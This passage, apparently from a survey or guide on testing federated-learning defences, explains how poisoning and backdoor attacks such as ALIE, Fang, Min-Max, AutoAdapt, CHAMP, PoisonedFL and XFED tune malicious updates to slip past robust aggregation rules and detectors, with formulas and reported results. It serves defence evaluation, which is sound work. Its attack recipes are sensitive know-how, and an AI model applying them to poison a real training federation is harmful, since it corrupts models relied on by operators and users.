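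The right $\varepsilon$ depends on the aggregation rule. If a share $\delta$ of clients is malicious and sends $-\varepsilon b$, where $b$ is the average honest update, plain averaging returns $(1-\delta-\delta\varepsilon)\,b$. This reverses direction only when $\varepsilon>(1-\delta)/\delta$. With 20% malicious clients, the attack therefore needs $\varepsilon>4$ to reverse the average, while $\varepsilon=0.1$ only shrinks it to 78% of the honest one.

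Against the median, the malicious values should be large. In the example given by Xie and colleagues, honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. When the attackers are one short of half, Xie and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible once every component of the true gradient is smaller than

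$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h-1}},$$

where $h$ is the number of honest clients and $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of any component. With 13 honest clients the threshold is $0.29\sigma$. The seven-client example is nowhere near it, because the honest average is about seven standard deviations from zero, and the attackers can slow training but not reverse it. A test that ends early in training may therefore miss this attack.

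Attacking Krum requires a small $\varepsilon$, because the malicious vector has to stay near the honest ones. The proof that the attack breaks Krum assumes the largest number of attackers the rule allows and requires, among other conditions, more than $2(\varepsilon+2)^2/\varepsilon^2+2$ honest clients. This threshold is 52 for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 884 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the attack broke Krum with 11 malicious clients and the median with 12. Both numbers are close to half of the clients, a far larger share than most deployments should expect.

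The attacker needs to estimate the honest average and know enough about the rule to choose $\varepsilon$. Xie and colleagues assume the attacker sees every honest gradient, but the attacker can instead estimate the average from honest gradients computed by the malicious clients, as in ALIE.

### Searching for the largest accepted step

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, from which the Fang split comes, contains the attack that most papers call the Fang attack and that Khan and colleagues call Stat-Opt. In the version for Krum, outlined earlier, every malicious client sends

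$$m = -\lambda s,$$

where $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the direction in which honest training moves parameter $j$, and a search on a private copy of Krum finds the largest usable $\lambda$. Here the starting point is the current global model, which corresponds to an update of zero. If the search fails, the attacker adds more copies of the crafted update and tries again.

Adding copies works because Krum counts them as neighbours. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious, so Krum scores each update on its 14 nearest neighbours. Three of a malicious update's neighbours are copies at distance zero, which leaves only 11 honest distances in its score. If honest updates with $d$ parameters lie at a squared distance of $2d\sigma^2$ from one another, Krum selects the malicious one as long as its squared distance to them is below

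$$\tfrac{14}{11}\times 2d\sigma^2 \approx 2.55\,d\sigma^2.$$

This permits a shift from the honest average of about 1.24 standard deviations in every parameter, compared with 1 for a lone attacker.

Against the trimmed mean, the attacker uses the same direction and sends a value at or beyond the most extreme honest value, on the side opposite to the parameter's movement. The attacker doesn't need to search for this value, because the seven-client table shows that values further out have no further effect. The Fang attack requires knowing the rule, but the attacker can estimate the direction $s$ from the malicious clients alone. If the attacker doesn't know the rule, Zhang and colleagues have the attacker assume one at random.

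The attacks called Min-Max and Min-Sum, which appeared in 2021 and in Shejwalkar's dissertation, replace the rule's condition with one that many rules share: the malicious update must not be more isolated than the honest ones. Both send $b+\gamma p$. Min-Max finds the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

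$$\max_i \lVert m-g_i\rVert \ \le\ \max_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert.$$

Min-Sum compares total squared distances:

$$\sum_i \lVert m-g_i\rVert^2 \ \le\ \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2.$$

*SoK* prints the right-hand side of the second condition as the sum of the distances over all honest pairs, which is a much looser limit than the one Shejwalkar describes.

In the seven-client example, the honest values range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the largest distance between them is 0.4. A malicious value below the average must stay within 0.4 of 1.2, so Min-Max sends 0.8. Min-Sum also sends 0.8, because a malicious 0.8 has the same total squared distance to the honest values, 0.30, as the honest 0.8 does. Both attacks find the value that does the most damage to the trimmed mean, without using the rule's formula.

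With many parameters and similar clients, Min-Max and Min-Sum both permit a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter. For 5 honest clients, Min-Max permits about 1.10 and Min-Sum about 0.89. For 40, the limits are about 1.01 and 0.99. This agrees with Shejwalkar's description of Min-Sum as the stricter of the two. ALIE permits only 0.29 with 20 attackers in 100 clients, which fits Shejwalkar's description of its steps as far too small. A shift of 1 moves the trimmed mean by 0.31 standard deviations, about three quarters of the most any attack could move it.

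Shejwalkar also built versions that use the actual aggregation rule's condition. In tests where all clients took part and 20% were malicious, these versions did more damage than the Fang attack in every setting, and Min-Max and Min-Sum did more damage than ALIE in most settings.

| Attack | Starting point | Direction | How the attacker sets the step | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | Honest average | Minus the standard deviation | Formula for $z$ | Mean and spread of honest updates |
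| Inner-product manipulation | Honest average | Minus the honest average | Chosen for the rule | Honest average and, to choose $\varepsilon$ well, the rule |
| Fang, for Krum | Current global model | Minus the sign of the honest change | Search on a copy of Krum | The rule and the direction of honest training |
| Min-Max | Honest average | Any of three listed below | Largest distance between honest updates | Honest updates or substitutes for them |
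| Min-Sum | Honest average | Any of three listed below | Largest total distance of an honest update | Honest updates or substitutes for them |

Min-Max and Min-Sum usually perturb the honest average in one of three directions: the negative of that average, the negative of its signs, or the negative of the standard deviation of the honest updates.

### Defences that predict the next update

When a defence keeps a record of each client, the acceptance region differs between clients and moves every round. FLDetector, for instance, computes its prediction for client $k$ from the client's previous update and the change in the global model:

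$$\hat g_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + \hat H_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat H_t$ is an estimate of how the gradient changes as the model moves. Each client's score is its average distance from the prediction over several rounds, and the server groups the clients by score. If the clients fall into separate groups, the server removes the one with the higher scores.

Khan and colleagues built an attack that starts from the prediction instead of the honest average. The malicious client computes $\hat g_t^k$ itself and sends

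$$m_t^k = \hat g_t^k + R\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert},$$

with $p$ one of the three usual directions. Honest clients never match their predictions exactly, and the attacker sets $R$ to the average distance between prediction and actual update. The malicious client's score is then about as high as an honest client's.

The server predicts the malicious client's next update from its last one, so the perturbation carries over into the prediction. If the attacker adds the same perturbation $R$ for ten rounds, the tenth update contains about $10R$, ignoring the effect of $\hat H_t$, even though the deviation from the prediction was ordinary in every round. A consistency check therefore limits how much an update can change in one round, but not how much it can change over many rounds.

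The table gives FLDetector's false negative rate under this attack, which is the percentage of malicious clients it failed to remove. The four figures in each cell are for tests in which 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of clients were malicious.

| Dataset | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100, 100, 80, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40, 60, 30, 30 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0, 0, 35, 33 | 100, 67, 67, 67 |
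| FEMNIST | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |

Khan and colleagues write that the rate was above zero in all but one setting, but their table shows two zeros, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD. The eight FEMNIST results add little, because FLDetector missed every malicious client there even without this attack. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results are the most informative, because FLDetector had caught every malicious client on both datasets under an older attack.

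On MNIST with FedSGD and 20 malicious clients out of 100, FLDetector removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. That left 44 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%.

These rates measure only evasion, which is easy on its own. A malicious client that sent exactly the predicted update would escape detection but might do no harm. A test of this kind should therefore report the model's accuracy alongside the detection rates.

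### Several detection metrics at once

A server may run several filters, and an update has to lie in the acceptance region of every one. If the attack moves the update along a single line, as Min-Max does, the attacker can run every filter at each step size, and the strictest filter determines the largest step that passes. Getting a backdoor past several filters is harder, because training can change every parameter separately and has to keep the backdoor working while satisfying the filters.

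In constrain-and-scale, the attacker has to find the penalty weight by trial and error, and the penalty still affects training when the update already looks normal. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with AutoAdapt, which treats each metric as a constraint and adjusts the penalty weights during training.

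The attacker first trains honest models on at least two malicious clients and measures them by every metric the defence uses. The lowest and highest values form the permitted range. For a metric $c$, the range becomes two conditions,

$$h_1 = c_{\min}-c \le 0,\qquad h_2 = c-c_{\max}\le 0,$$

and the attacker minimises

$$L = f + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_j\Big(\max(0,\ \mu_j+\alpha h_j)^2-\mu_j^2\Big),$$

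where $f$ is the ordinary loss on clean and backdoored examples. Each condition has its own weight $\mu_j$. After every optimisation step, $\mu_j$ grows by $\alpha h_j$ if the update violates the condition and returns to zero if it satisfies it. This technique is a variant of the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints.

Suppose the permitted range for a distance is 0.4 to 0.5, the malicious model is at 0.6 and $\alpha=10$. The distance exceeds the upper limit by 0.1, so the penalty pushes it down with a strength of $10\times0.1=1$. If the distance is still 0.6 after the step, $\mu$ has risen from 0 to 1 and the push doubles to 2. Once the distance reaches 0.45, $\mu$ is reset to zero, both penalties vanish and training continues on the backdoor alone. Krauß and colleagues added this reset to the standard method. Without it, a large weight left over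 from the upper condition could push the distance below 0.4, and the two conditions would work against each other.

AutoAdapt sets $\alpha$ automatically by comparing the size of the loss with the size of the violations, and caps it at 10. It switches off the optimiser's momentum because it would carry the model past the range. It also keeps the best version found so far.

Krauß and colleagues tested AutoAdapt on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, using a backdoor that made the model classify green cars as birds. They gave all clients similar data, because differences between clients widen the permitted ranges and make evasion easier. The most demanding test applied two metrics, cosine and Euclidean distance from the global model, to each of seven groups of layers, which makes 28 conditions. AutoAdapt fully satisfied 26 of them within two to four passes through the data and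 missed the other two by a negligible amount. The single-penalty method worked against one or two metrics on the whole model, but failed on at least one layer when it had to match every layer separately.

They then attacked four existing defences. One grouped models by cosine distance, and under attack it discarded an honest model and kept all the malicious ones. The attack also bypassed FoolsGold, which compares the last layer of the clients' updates. Krum and MultiKrum selected only poisoned models, and the new global model's attack success rate was 100%. Krum's guarantee covers at most 8 malicious clients out of 20, and this test had 9, so Krum's failure here does not contradict its guarantee.

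AutoAdapt also saves time. A client took 229 seconds to try nine penalty weights with the older method and 15 to 21 seconds with AutoAdapt. The headline 15-fold speedup is for the case where the constraints apply only in the last pass. Most of the gain comes from not repeating the training nine times, since a single run of the older method took 25 seconds.

The attacker still has to express every check as a function that training can minimise, which Krauß and colleagues admit can be very difficult. A check that replays a client's history or makes a random choice may have no such function. AutoAdapt also tends to leave the metrics at the edge of their ranges, so several malicious updates may look suspiciously alike. Krauß and colleagues suggest giving each malicious client a slightly different range.

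### Why an attack built for the defence may still do little damage

A defence can pass such a test only because the tester's attack was weak, for example because it pushed parameters in a poorly chosen direction. ALIE, as described above, lowers every parameter, including those that honest training is also lowering. On those parameters, the push may help training. ALIE still did plenty of damage in the experiments of Baruch and colleagues, partly because pushes in the same direction accumulate over many rounds, but an attacker who knows which way honest training is moving each parameter can do more.

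The best direction depends on the shape of the acceptance region. Krum limits the total distance, and at a given distance, moving opposite to the honest average opposes training most strongly. The trimmed mean limits each parameter separately. For example, if the honest averages of two parameters are 1 and 0.1, and the attacker can shift each by up to 0.2, then moving opposite to the honest average shifts them by 0.2 and 0.02, which uses only a tenth of the second limit. Using only the signs of the averages, the attacker can shift both parameters by the full 0.2 against training. Shejwalkar chose the direction separately for each dataset. Testers can check a direction before testing the defence by shifting every client's update along it on a server that only averages, as Baruch and colleagues did. If accuracy hardly falls, either the direction is poor or the dataset is too easy.

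The stealth condition may also be stricter than the defence requires. For example, ALIE's formula requires control of the median even when the server runs a trimmed mean. AutoAdapt can have the same problem if the attacker takes the permitted range from two honest models, since 20 honest models would vary more. Conditions on metrics that the server never checks also reduce the damage without making the attack harder to detect. The tester can check whether the condition is too strict by logging the defence's own scores for every client. If malicious clients score well inside the honest range, there is room for a larger step.

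Untuned attack parameters are the easiest failure to fix. In inner-product manipulation, $\varepsilon=0.1$ suits an attack on Krum but cannot reverse the average at any realistic share of malicious clients. A tester who copies that value from an earlier paper will conclude that averaging resists the attack. Trying $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 adds four training runs for each configuration. ALIE's $z$, the weight of a stealth penalty and the learning rate malicious clients use for a backdoor also need tuning. A tester who tunes the defence's clipping bound or trimming fraction on the task should spend at least as much effort tuning the attack.

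## Attackers who learn the rule from the global model

An attacker who knows neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates can still experiment on the live system. Even with secure aggregation, the server has to reveal each new global model to the clients it selects next, and that model reflects the updates the server accepted in the previous round.

In each round of the experiment, the attacker sends an update, observes the next global model, infers whether the update had an effect, and adjusts the next one. Suppose nine honest clients send values near 1 for some parameter, and the server ignores any value whose magnitude exceeds a limit that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker sends −4. The average will be about 0.5 if the server accepts this value and about 1 if it doesn't. The parameter moves by 1.02, so the attacker infers that the server ignored −4 and tries −2 in the next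 round. This time the parameter moves by 0.68, close to the 0.7 expected if the server accepted the value. The limit therefore lies between 2 and 4, so the attacker tries −3 next.

An attacker who learns the rule from the global model runs the same search as one with a private copy of the rule, but each trial uses up a real training round. The attacker also learns only which of their own updates get through, though that is usually enough for an attack.

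### Detecting whether the server absorbed a backdoor

Honest training changes every parameter at once, so in practice the attacker needs a better test than watching a single parameter. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) uses a classifier as that test in an attack called Chameleon Poisoning (CHAMP).

In every round, the attacker splits the malicious clients' data into six parts and trains a reference model on each. Three of these models learn the backdoor from data with the trigger on 30%, 20% and 10% of the images in the class under attack, and the other three train on clean data. The attacker shows triggered images to all six models and trains a simple classifier to tell poisoned models' outputs from clean ones. The attacker then shows the same images to the new global model and uses $v_t$, the share of its outputs that the classifier labels as poisoned,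 to estimate whether the server absorbed the backdoor. The method is based on membership inference, but the attacker looks for traces of their own data.

This estimate sets the balance of the next update. The malicious client minimises

$$L = L_{\text{poison}} + \alpha_t\,L_{\text{near}},\qquad \alpha_t = 1-\frac1k\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t}v_i,$$

where $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the loss on the poisoned data and $L_{\text{near}}$ measures how far the malicious model has moved from the global model. If the last five estimates are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average is 0.4 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.6. When the server filters the updates out, $v$ falls, $\alpha_t$ rises and the next update stays closer to the global model. When they get through, $\alpha_t$ falls and the attacker concentrates on the backdoor.

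McGaughey and colleagues tested CHAMP with ten clients, one of them malicious. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square. The table compares CHAMP's attack success rate, in per cent, with that of ordinary data poisoning. AlignIns filters updates by direction, RLR reduces the influence of updates when clients disagree about direction, and RFA takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

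| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| MultiKrum | 0 | 99 | 1 | 83 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 96 | 1 | 82 |
| AlignIns | 0 | 98 | 2 | 34 |
| RLR | 30 | 100 | 26 | 97 |
| Median | 24 | 20 | 18 | 29 |
| Trimmed mean | 28 | 26 | 23 | 37 |
| RFA | 100 | 98 | 43 | 46 |
| FoolsGold | 99 | 99 | 47 | 48 |

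The abstract reports an average increase of 47.07% in attack success. This must mean percentage points, because the average difference over the 18 comparisons is 46.9 points, while the relative increase against Krum on Fashion-MNIST is almost 490-fold. Success rose by about 82 points against the first five defences but only about 2 against the other four. RFA and FoolsGold had hardly reduced the ordinary attack's success, so there was little room for improvement. The median and trimmed mean work parameter by parameter, which makes it harder for the classifier to detect whether the server used the malicious update.

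On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning succeeded 51% of the time against plain averaging. CHAMP succeeded more often than that against each of Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan and RLR. Averaging dilutes a malicious update with nine honest ones, whereas Krum selects a single update and applies it unchanged.

These results show that the attack can work, but they make it look somewhat easier than it is. All clients had similar data and took part in every round, so the attacker got feedback every time. McGaughey and colleagues also chose the best of three distance measures for each defence, which an attacker who doesn't know the defence could not do. Using only one of them, the Huber loss, lowers the average gain on CIFAR-10 from 43 points to 38.

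It is less clear how much of the gain comes from feedback, because the ordinary attack in the table has no camouflage. The older constrain-and-scale attack already used this kind of penalty, with a fixed weight. McGaughey and colleagues compared their classifier with a simpler feedback signal, the attack success rate on the global model. With a one-pixel trigger, the attack using this simpler signal soon got its updates accepted but kept them too conservative, because the success rate stayed low while the backdoor was still forming. This result supports the classifier as a source of feedback, but a comparison with a well-tuned fixed weight would show what feedback itself adds.

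### Why attacks with changing directions cancel

An untargeted attacker can look for something simpler than a backdoor, namely whether the model has moved in the attacker's chosen direction. This works best when the direction stays the same. If $u_1,\dots,u_{100}$ are steps of length 1, their sum has squared length

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i u_i\Big\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+2\sum_{i<j}\langle u_i,u_j\rangle .$$

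The first term is 100. If the directions are random, the inner products average zero, so the total movement is about $\sqrt{100}=10$ steps. If all the directions are the same, each of the 4,950 pairs adds 2, so the squared length is 10,000 and the total movement is 100 steps.

In their work on fake clients, Xie and colleagues found that existing attacks lost much of their effect in this way. Using MNIST and the trimmed mean, they measured how many entries of the malicious update changed sign between rounds. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the Fang attack flipped about 10% of the signs per round, and the model's error was high. Later it flipped more than 40%, and the model recovered. If each sign flips independently at these rates, 100 equal steps move an entry about as far as 29 steps in one direction in the first case, and 12 in the second. The flips increase because the Fang attack opposes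 the direction of honest training, which becomes less steady as the model converges.

Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random vector of plus and minus signs, $s$, at the start and keeps it throughout. Moving a model a short way in a random direction does little harm, but moving it far enough reduces it to guessing. The attack on centred clipping's reference point also relied on keeping a consistent direction. An attacker using PoisonedFL doesn't need to know the honest updates or the rule, because the direction is random and the sizes of the malicious updates come from past global models.

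### Setting the size of the attack from feedback

PoisonedFL sets the relative size of each entry in the next malicious update by estimating what honest clients sent. The difference between the last two global models is the previous aggregate, a mixture of honest and malicious updates. The attacker knows the malicious part, rescales it to the length of the aggregate and subtracts it from the aggregate. The absolute values of the remainder give the relative sizes of the entries, and $s$ gives their signs.

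The overall length is

$$\lambda_t=c_t\,\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert .$$

The multiplier $c_t$ starts at 8, and the attacker uses a statistical test to decide whether to lower it. The attacker counts the parameters that have moved in the direction given by $s$ over about 50 rounds. If the server filtered out every malicious update, each parameter has an even chance of matching. In a model with a million parameters, chance alone produces more than about 501,160 matches only 1% of the time. If the count is higher than that, the attacker keeps $c_t$. Otherwise the attacker multiplies it by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5, which it reaches after eight failed tests.

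The test detects very weak effects, since 50.12% of parameters moving the right way is enough to pass. A malicious update usually still has a detectable effect after the server clips it to a small fraction of its length, so a pass doesn't mean the attack is doing much damage. The multiplier also never rises again, so an attacker who shrinks the updates too far can't correct the mistake.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The server drew 10% of all clients each round. On CIFAR-10, the test error without an attack was 34% to 38% under eight defences. PoisonedFL raised it to between 80% and 90%, close to the 90% error of random guessing. Under older attacks, the error against MultiKrum did not exceed 45%, even though most of those attacks had access to every genuine client's update. PoisonedFL was weakest on the shopping data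 under FLAME, where it raised the error from 12% to 28%. With 60 fake clients, it still broke all the defences tested on CIFAR-10 except MultiKrum and FLAME.

Using feedback to set the length of the malicious updates helped only against some defences. When Xie and colleagues used a very large fixed length instead, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, because each of these limits an extreme update without removing its influence. The adaptive version did much better against MultiKrum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates.

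A constant sign vector is also a recognisable pattern. Xie and colleagues built a detector that counts how often the signs in each client's update change, and it found the fake clients reliably. When they changed the attack to flip more than about 8% of the signs at random each round, the detector failed and the attack still ruined the model. A second detector looked for fake clients that sent nearly identical updates, but adding enough random noise to the updates' magnitudes defeated it too.

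A later test gives reason for caution about these results. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ran PoisonedFL on MNIST with 100 clients, all of which took part. It lowered accuracy by 5 points under MultiKrum, 7 under FLTrust and 4 under FLAME, compared with 73, 85 and 86 in the original experiments. The later test ran for 275 rounds, while the MNIST experiment on flipping signs ran for at least about 2,500. The two tests also differed in the number of clients, the division of the data and the model, so the number of rounds may not be the main reason for the smaller drops in accuracy. Mouri and colleagues consider PoisonedFL highly sensitive to its parameters and poorly suited to cross-silo training.

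### Rehearsing in a simulated federation

CHAMP and PoisonedFL follow adjustment rules that a person wrote. An attacker can instead learn how to adjust through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher numerical rewards. Li, Sun and Zheng applied this approach to poisoning in 2022, training the attacker in a simulated federation.

In general terms, such an attack needs a state, an action and a reward. The state describes what the attacker can see at the start of a round, such as the current global model and how many malicious clients the server has selected. The action is the next malicious update, or a few numbers that determine it, since searching over a million separate entries would be impractical. The reward can be the rise in the global model's loss after the server has combined the updates. The program learns a policy,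 a function from states to actions, that maximises the total reward over many rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight. A policy of this kind can accept little damage now in exchange for more damage later. It might behave well while a defence builds up a record of each client, for example, and only then attack. Min-Max and other attacks that maximise the effect of a single round cannot plan in this way.

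Learning a policy can take thousands of training runs, so the attacker needs a simulator. The simulator has to reproduce the aggregation rule and its parameters, the number of clients, how the server samples them, their training settings, and data similar to theirs. Errors in any of these can produce a policy that works only in simulation. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can train against several likely ones and include in the state how the global model recently changed in response to the attacker's updates. The policy can then respond differently to servers that clip updates and servers that reject them. An evaluator has the real rule and can simulate it exactly, but the result then applies to an attacker who knows the rule. A claim about attackers who don't know it needs a separate test in which the simulator leaves out the rule under test.

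### How much coordination malicious clients need

Most of the attacks described so far work best when malicious clients exchange information. Mouri and colleagues consider malware that infects many phones, each of which acts alone. In their attack, XFED, each client computes an honest result $g$ from its own data and sends

$$m=g-\mu\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If $g$ has length 1 and $\mu=1.5$, the client sends $-0.5g$, which points backwards. If $\mu=0.5$, it sends $0.5g$, which points in the right direction and only slows training. The clients don't need to exchange messages to agree, because they run the same code and start from the same global model.

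The client estimates $\mu$ from past changes in the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the changes from that median. If a parameter has changed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, which gives 0.6. This figure would be the same if the unusual change of 0.9 were even larger. $\mu$ is the length of the vector of these figures. A client using XFED therefore learns how far the server normally lets the model move, but it doesn't check whether the server accepted the client's last update.

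The formulas in *XFED* define $g$ as the client's full set of trained parameters, but the text describes it as an update. The attack shrinks the whole model towards zero under the first definition and reverses training under the second, so testers reproducing it should state which one they used.

On MNIST, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, XFED lowered accuracy by 79 points under FLAME and 81 under SignGuard, which filters updates by the pattern of their signs. It lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. The Fang attack, which is designed for particular rules, lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 21 points. FLTrust had the smallest losses, at 2 to 9 points across the main tests. But on the shopping data, its accuracy without an attack fell from 74% to 62% when Mouri and colleagues made the classes in the server's dataset very uneven.

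They also tested XFED in cross-device training, but assumed that each phone receives the global model every round. The server selected 1% of clients per round, so a phone would take part about five times in 500 rounds. If it received the model only then, it would have too few observations to estimate typical changes between rounds, unless it got more from other infected phones.

At the other extreme, a single orchestrator can run the whole attack. In Fed-ADR, which Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, describe, malicious clients send their updates to the attacker's own server before the real one. Some flip labels, while others add noise or reverse their gradients. The orchestrator draws several candidate perturbations for the second group, runs each through a copy of the server's defence and picks the one with the highest score:

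$$\text{score}=\text{MMR}+\text{BMR}-4F.$$

MMR and BMR are the defence's false negative and false positive rates, and $F$ is the number of times it flags malicious clients. The first two terms add up to at most 2, while each flagged malicious client carries a penalty of 4, so in practice the orchestrator first minimises the number of malicious clients flagged and then tries to get honest clients flagged.

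Shaaban and colleagues tested Fed-ADR against MUD-HoG, a defence that tracks the history of each client's gradients. With 10% malicious clients, accuracy fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Central control made the attack more effective when attackers were few. On Fashion-MNIST, with 10 malicious clients out of 100, accuracy stayed below 35% under a single orchestrator but recovered to nearly 75% when three orchestrators divided the clients among them. With 30 malicious clients, the model collapsed with either setup.

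Fed-ADR adapts to the defence by simulating it, so it needs to know the server's rule. Shaaban and colleagues don't try to infer the rule during training and leave that to future work, but one of their experiments shows why doing so would help. The orchestrator prepared its attack for MUD-HoG while the server used another rule. With 20% malicious clients, plain averaging, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold still collapsed. Krum failed at first but began to recover around round 30 and reached 60% to 70% accuracy. An orchestrator that watched the global model for signs of recovery could have changed its attack at that point.

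### What limits probing

The main obstacle for attackers in cross-device training is that the server rarely selects malicious clients. Attackers normally see the global model only in rounds that include one. PoisonedFL also needs the previous global model, so the server has to select malicious clients in two consecutive rounds. The table applies this to the 1,500 rounds of the keyboard test described earlier, assuming that malicious clients share what they see.

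| Malicious share | Rounds with a malicious client | Pairs of consecutive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 73 | 4 |
| 1% | 592 | 234 |

At the lowest share, the attacker can observe the model only about once every 200 rounds, and honest training may erase any trace of its previous update in between. Xie and colleagues found that varying the share of clients drawn per round from 1% to 100% hardly affected PoisonedFL. But 240 of their 1,440 clients were fake, so even when the server drew only 14 clients, it selected at least one fake client in about 92% of rounds.

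Noise from honest clients hides an attacker's effect on the global model less than one might expect. Suppose the server averages 5,000 clients, whose values for each parameter vary around zero, and one malicious client sends values one standard deviation in size. This shifts each parameter's average by only 0.014 of the average's own standard deviation. About 50.56% of the parameters then move in the attacker's direction, well above the 50.12% that PoisonedFL's test requires in a model with a million parameters. Honest updates also share a direction, which weakens the signal, but the calculation shows how much the attacker gains from counting a million parameters. Noise affects a backdoor probe more, because the probe gets only one measurement from each triggered image.

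An experiment with few training rounds can end before the attack has adapted. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, CHAMP's success rate rose from 12% after 50 rounds to 97% after 100 against RLR, and from 17% to 79% against Bulyan. PoisonedFL's first test uses about 50 rounds of data, so a 100-round run contains only two non-overlapping periods of that length.

Delaying or withholding the model helps only against some attackers. The server has to send the current model to the clients selected to train it, but it can avoid sending it to the others, so an attacker sees the current model only when selected. A data-only attacker gets less information because they see only what the released app does. If the operator releases a new version every 50 rounds, a training run of 1,500 rounds gives this attacker 30 observations, each combining the effects of 50 rounds.

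### Budgeting rounds and observations

An evaluator should match the number of rounds to the deployment and record the rounds in which a malicious client sent an update, the global models the attacker saw, and the gaps between them. Two tests of 1,500 rounds are hardly comparable if the attacker saw 7 models in one and 592 in the other. The usual simulation gives the attacker every global model, which is realistic for a hospital consortium but may be far more than an attacker would see in a fleet of phones.

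An attack's settings have to suit the number of observations the attacker gets. In the 100-round consortium test described earlier, PoisonedFL's 50-round window leaves little time to adapt. With a large model, a 10-round window should still give a clear signal, and it allows ten separate tests. If the attacker tests after every round, successive windows overlap almost completely, so eight failures in a row can shrink the updates to the minimum before the effect of the first reduction shows. The attacker can avoid this by waiting for a new window after each change.

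Rehearsals on the attacker's own computers use no rounds of the real training run, so the evaluator should allow them and report the computing they use separately. The attacker can use them to choose the window, the starting size and the distance measure. The final test should then use new random seeds, with no further changes to the attack except those it makes itself.

Each feedback attack also needs to be compared with two other attacks. Running the same attack without feedback, with its weight or size fixed at the best value found in rehearsal, shows whether feedback helps. Running a rule-aware attack with the same clients shows how much protection comes from keeping the rule secret. For the consortium, testing three attacks at three shares of malicious clients with five seeds takes 45 training runs for each defence and division of the data.

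The evaluator should plot the attack's success against both rounds and observations. If the curve is still rising when training ends, as it was for CHAMP halfway through its CIFAR-10 runs, the evaluator can extend the test or claim only that the defence held for that number of rounds. Extending the test is better if the operator plans to keep training the model after release, because the attacker will keep receiving feedback.

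## Testing defences that respond to the attacker

An attacker who learns from the global model relies on the server treating the next update much as it treated the last one. Some defences undermine this by changing how they weight clients, or which rule they use, during training. Others apply so many checks that an attacker struggles to satisfy them all. Both kinds make attacks harder, but they follow a procedure, and an attacker who knows that procedure can test attacks against it in advance.

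### Six measures at once

Krauß and Dmitrienko designed MESAS to stop their own strong adaptive adversary. MESAS compares each client's trained model with the current global model on six measures, both for the whole model and for each layer.

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | How far the client's model has moved |
| Cosine distance | The angle between the client's model and the global model |
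| COUNT | How many parameters increased |
| VAR | How widely the parameters vary |
| MAX | The largest change in any one parameter |
| MIN | The smallest change that is not zero |

For each measure, the server finds the median of the clients' values and compares the distances from the median to the values above it with the distances to those below. If all clients are honest, the two sets of distances should be similar. Three statistical tests compare their means, spreads and distributions, and a fourth check looks for values more than three standard deviations out. When a test detects an attack, the server splits the clients into two groups by that measure and removes the smaller one. It repeats this until no test detects an attack.

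The defence relies on the measures interfering with one another, so that correcting one changes another. Suppose the global model is (1, 0) and a malicious update is (0, 1). The client's model is then (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the global model. If the attacker halves the update to pass the distance check, the model becomes (1, 0.5) and the angle falls to 27 degrees. COUNT is hard to use as a training penalty because it depends only on the sign of each change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. MAX and MIN each depend on one parameter at a time, so training that shrinks the largest change does not act on the second largest.

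In the main experiments, nine of 20 clients tried to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model that had already trained for 50 honest rounds. With 30% of the malicious clients' data poisoned, the attack success rate was 62% under plain averaging and 2% under MESAS. When clients held random classes in random proportions, it was 77% under averaging, between 53% and 90% under the other defences, and again 2% under MESAS. Krauß and Dmitrienko also attacked MESAS adaptively, matching both distances, MAX, and MIN to honest values. In a few experiments they matched VAR too, which greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, but they never managed to match COUNT as well.

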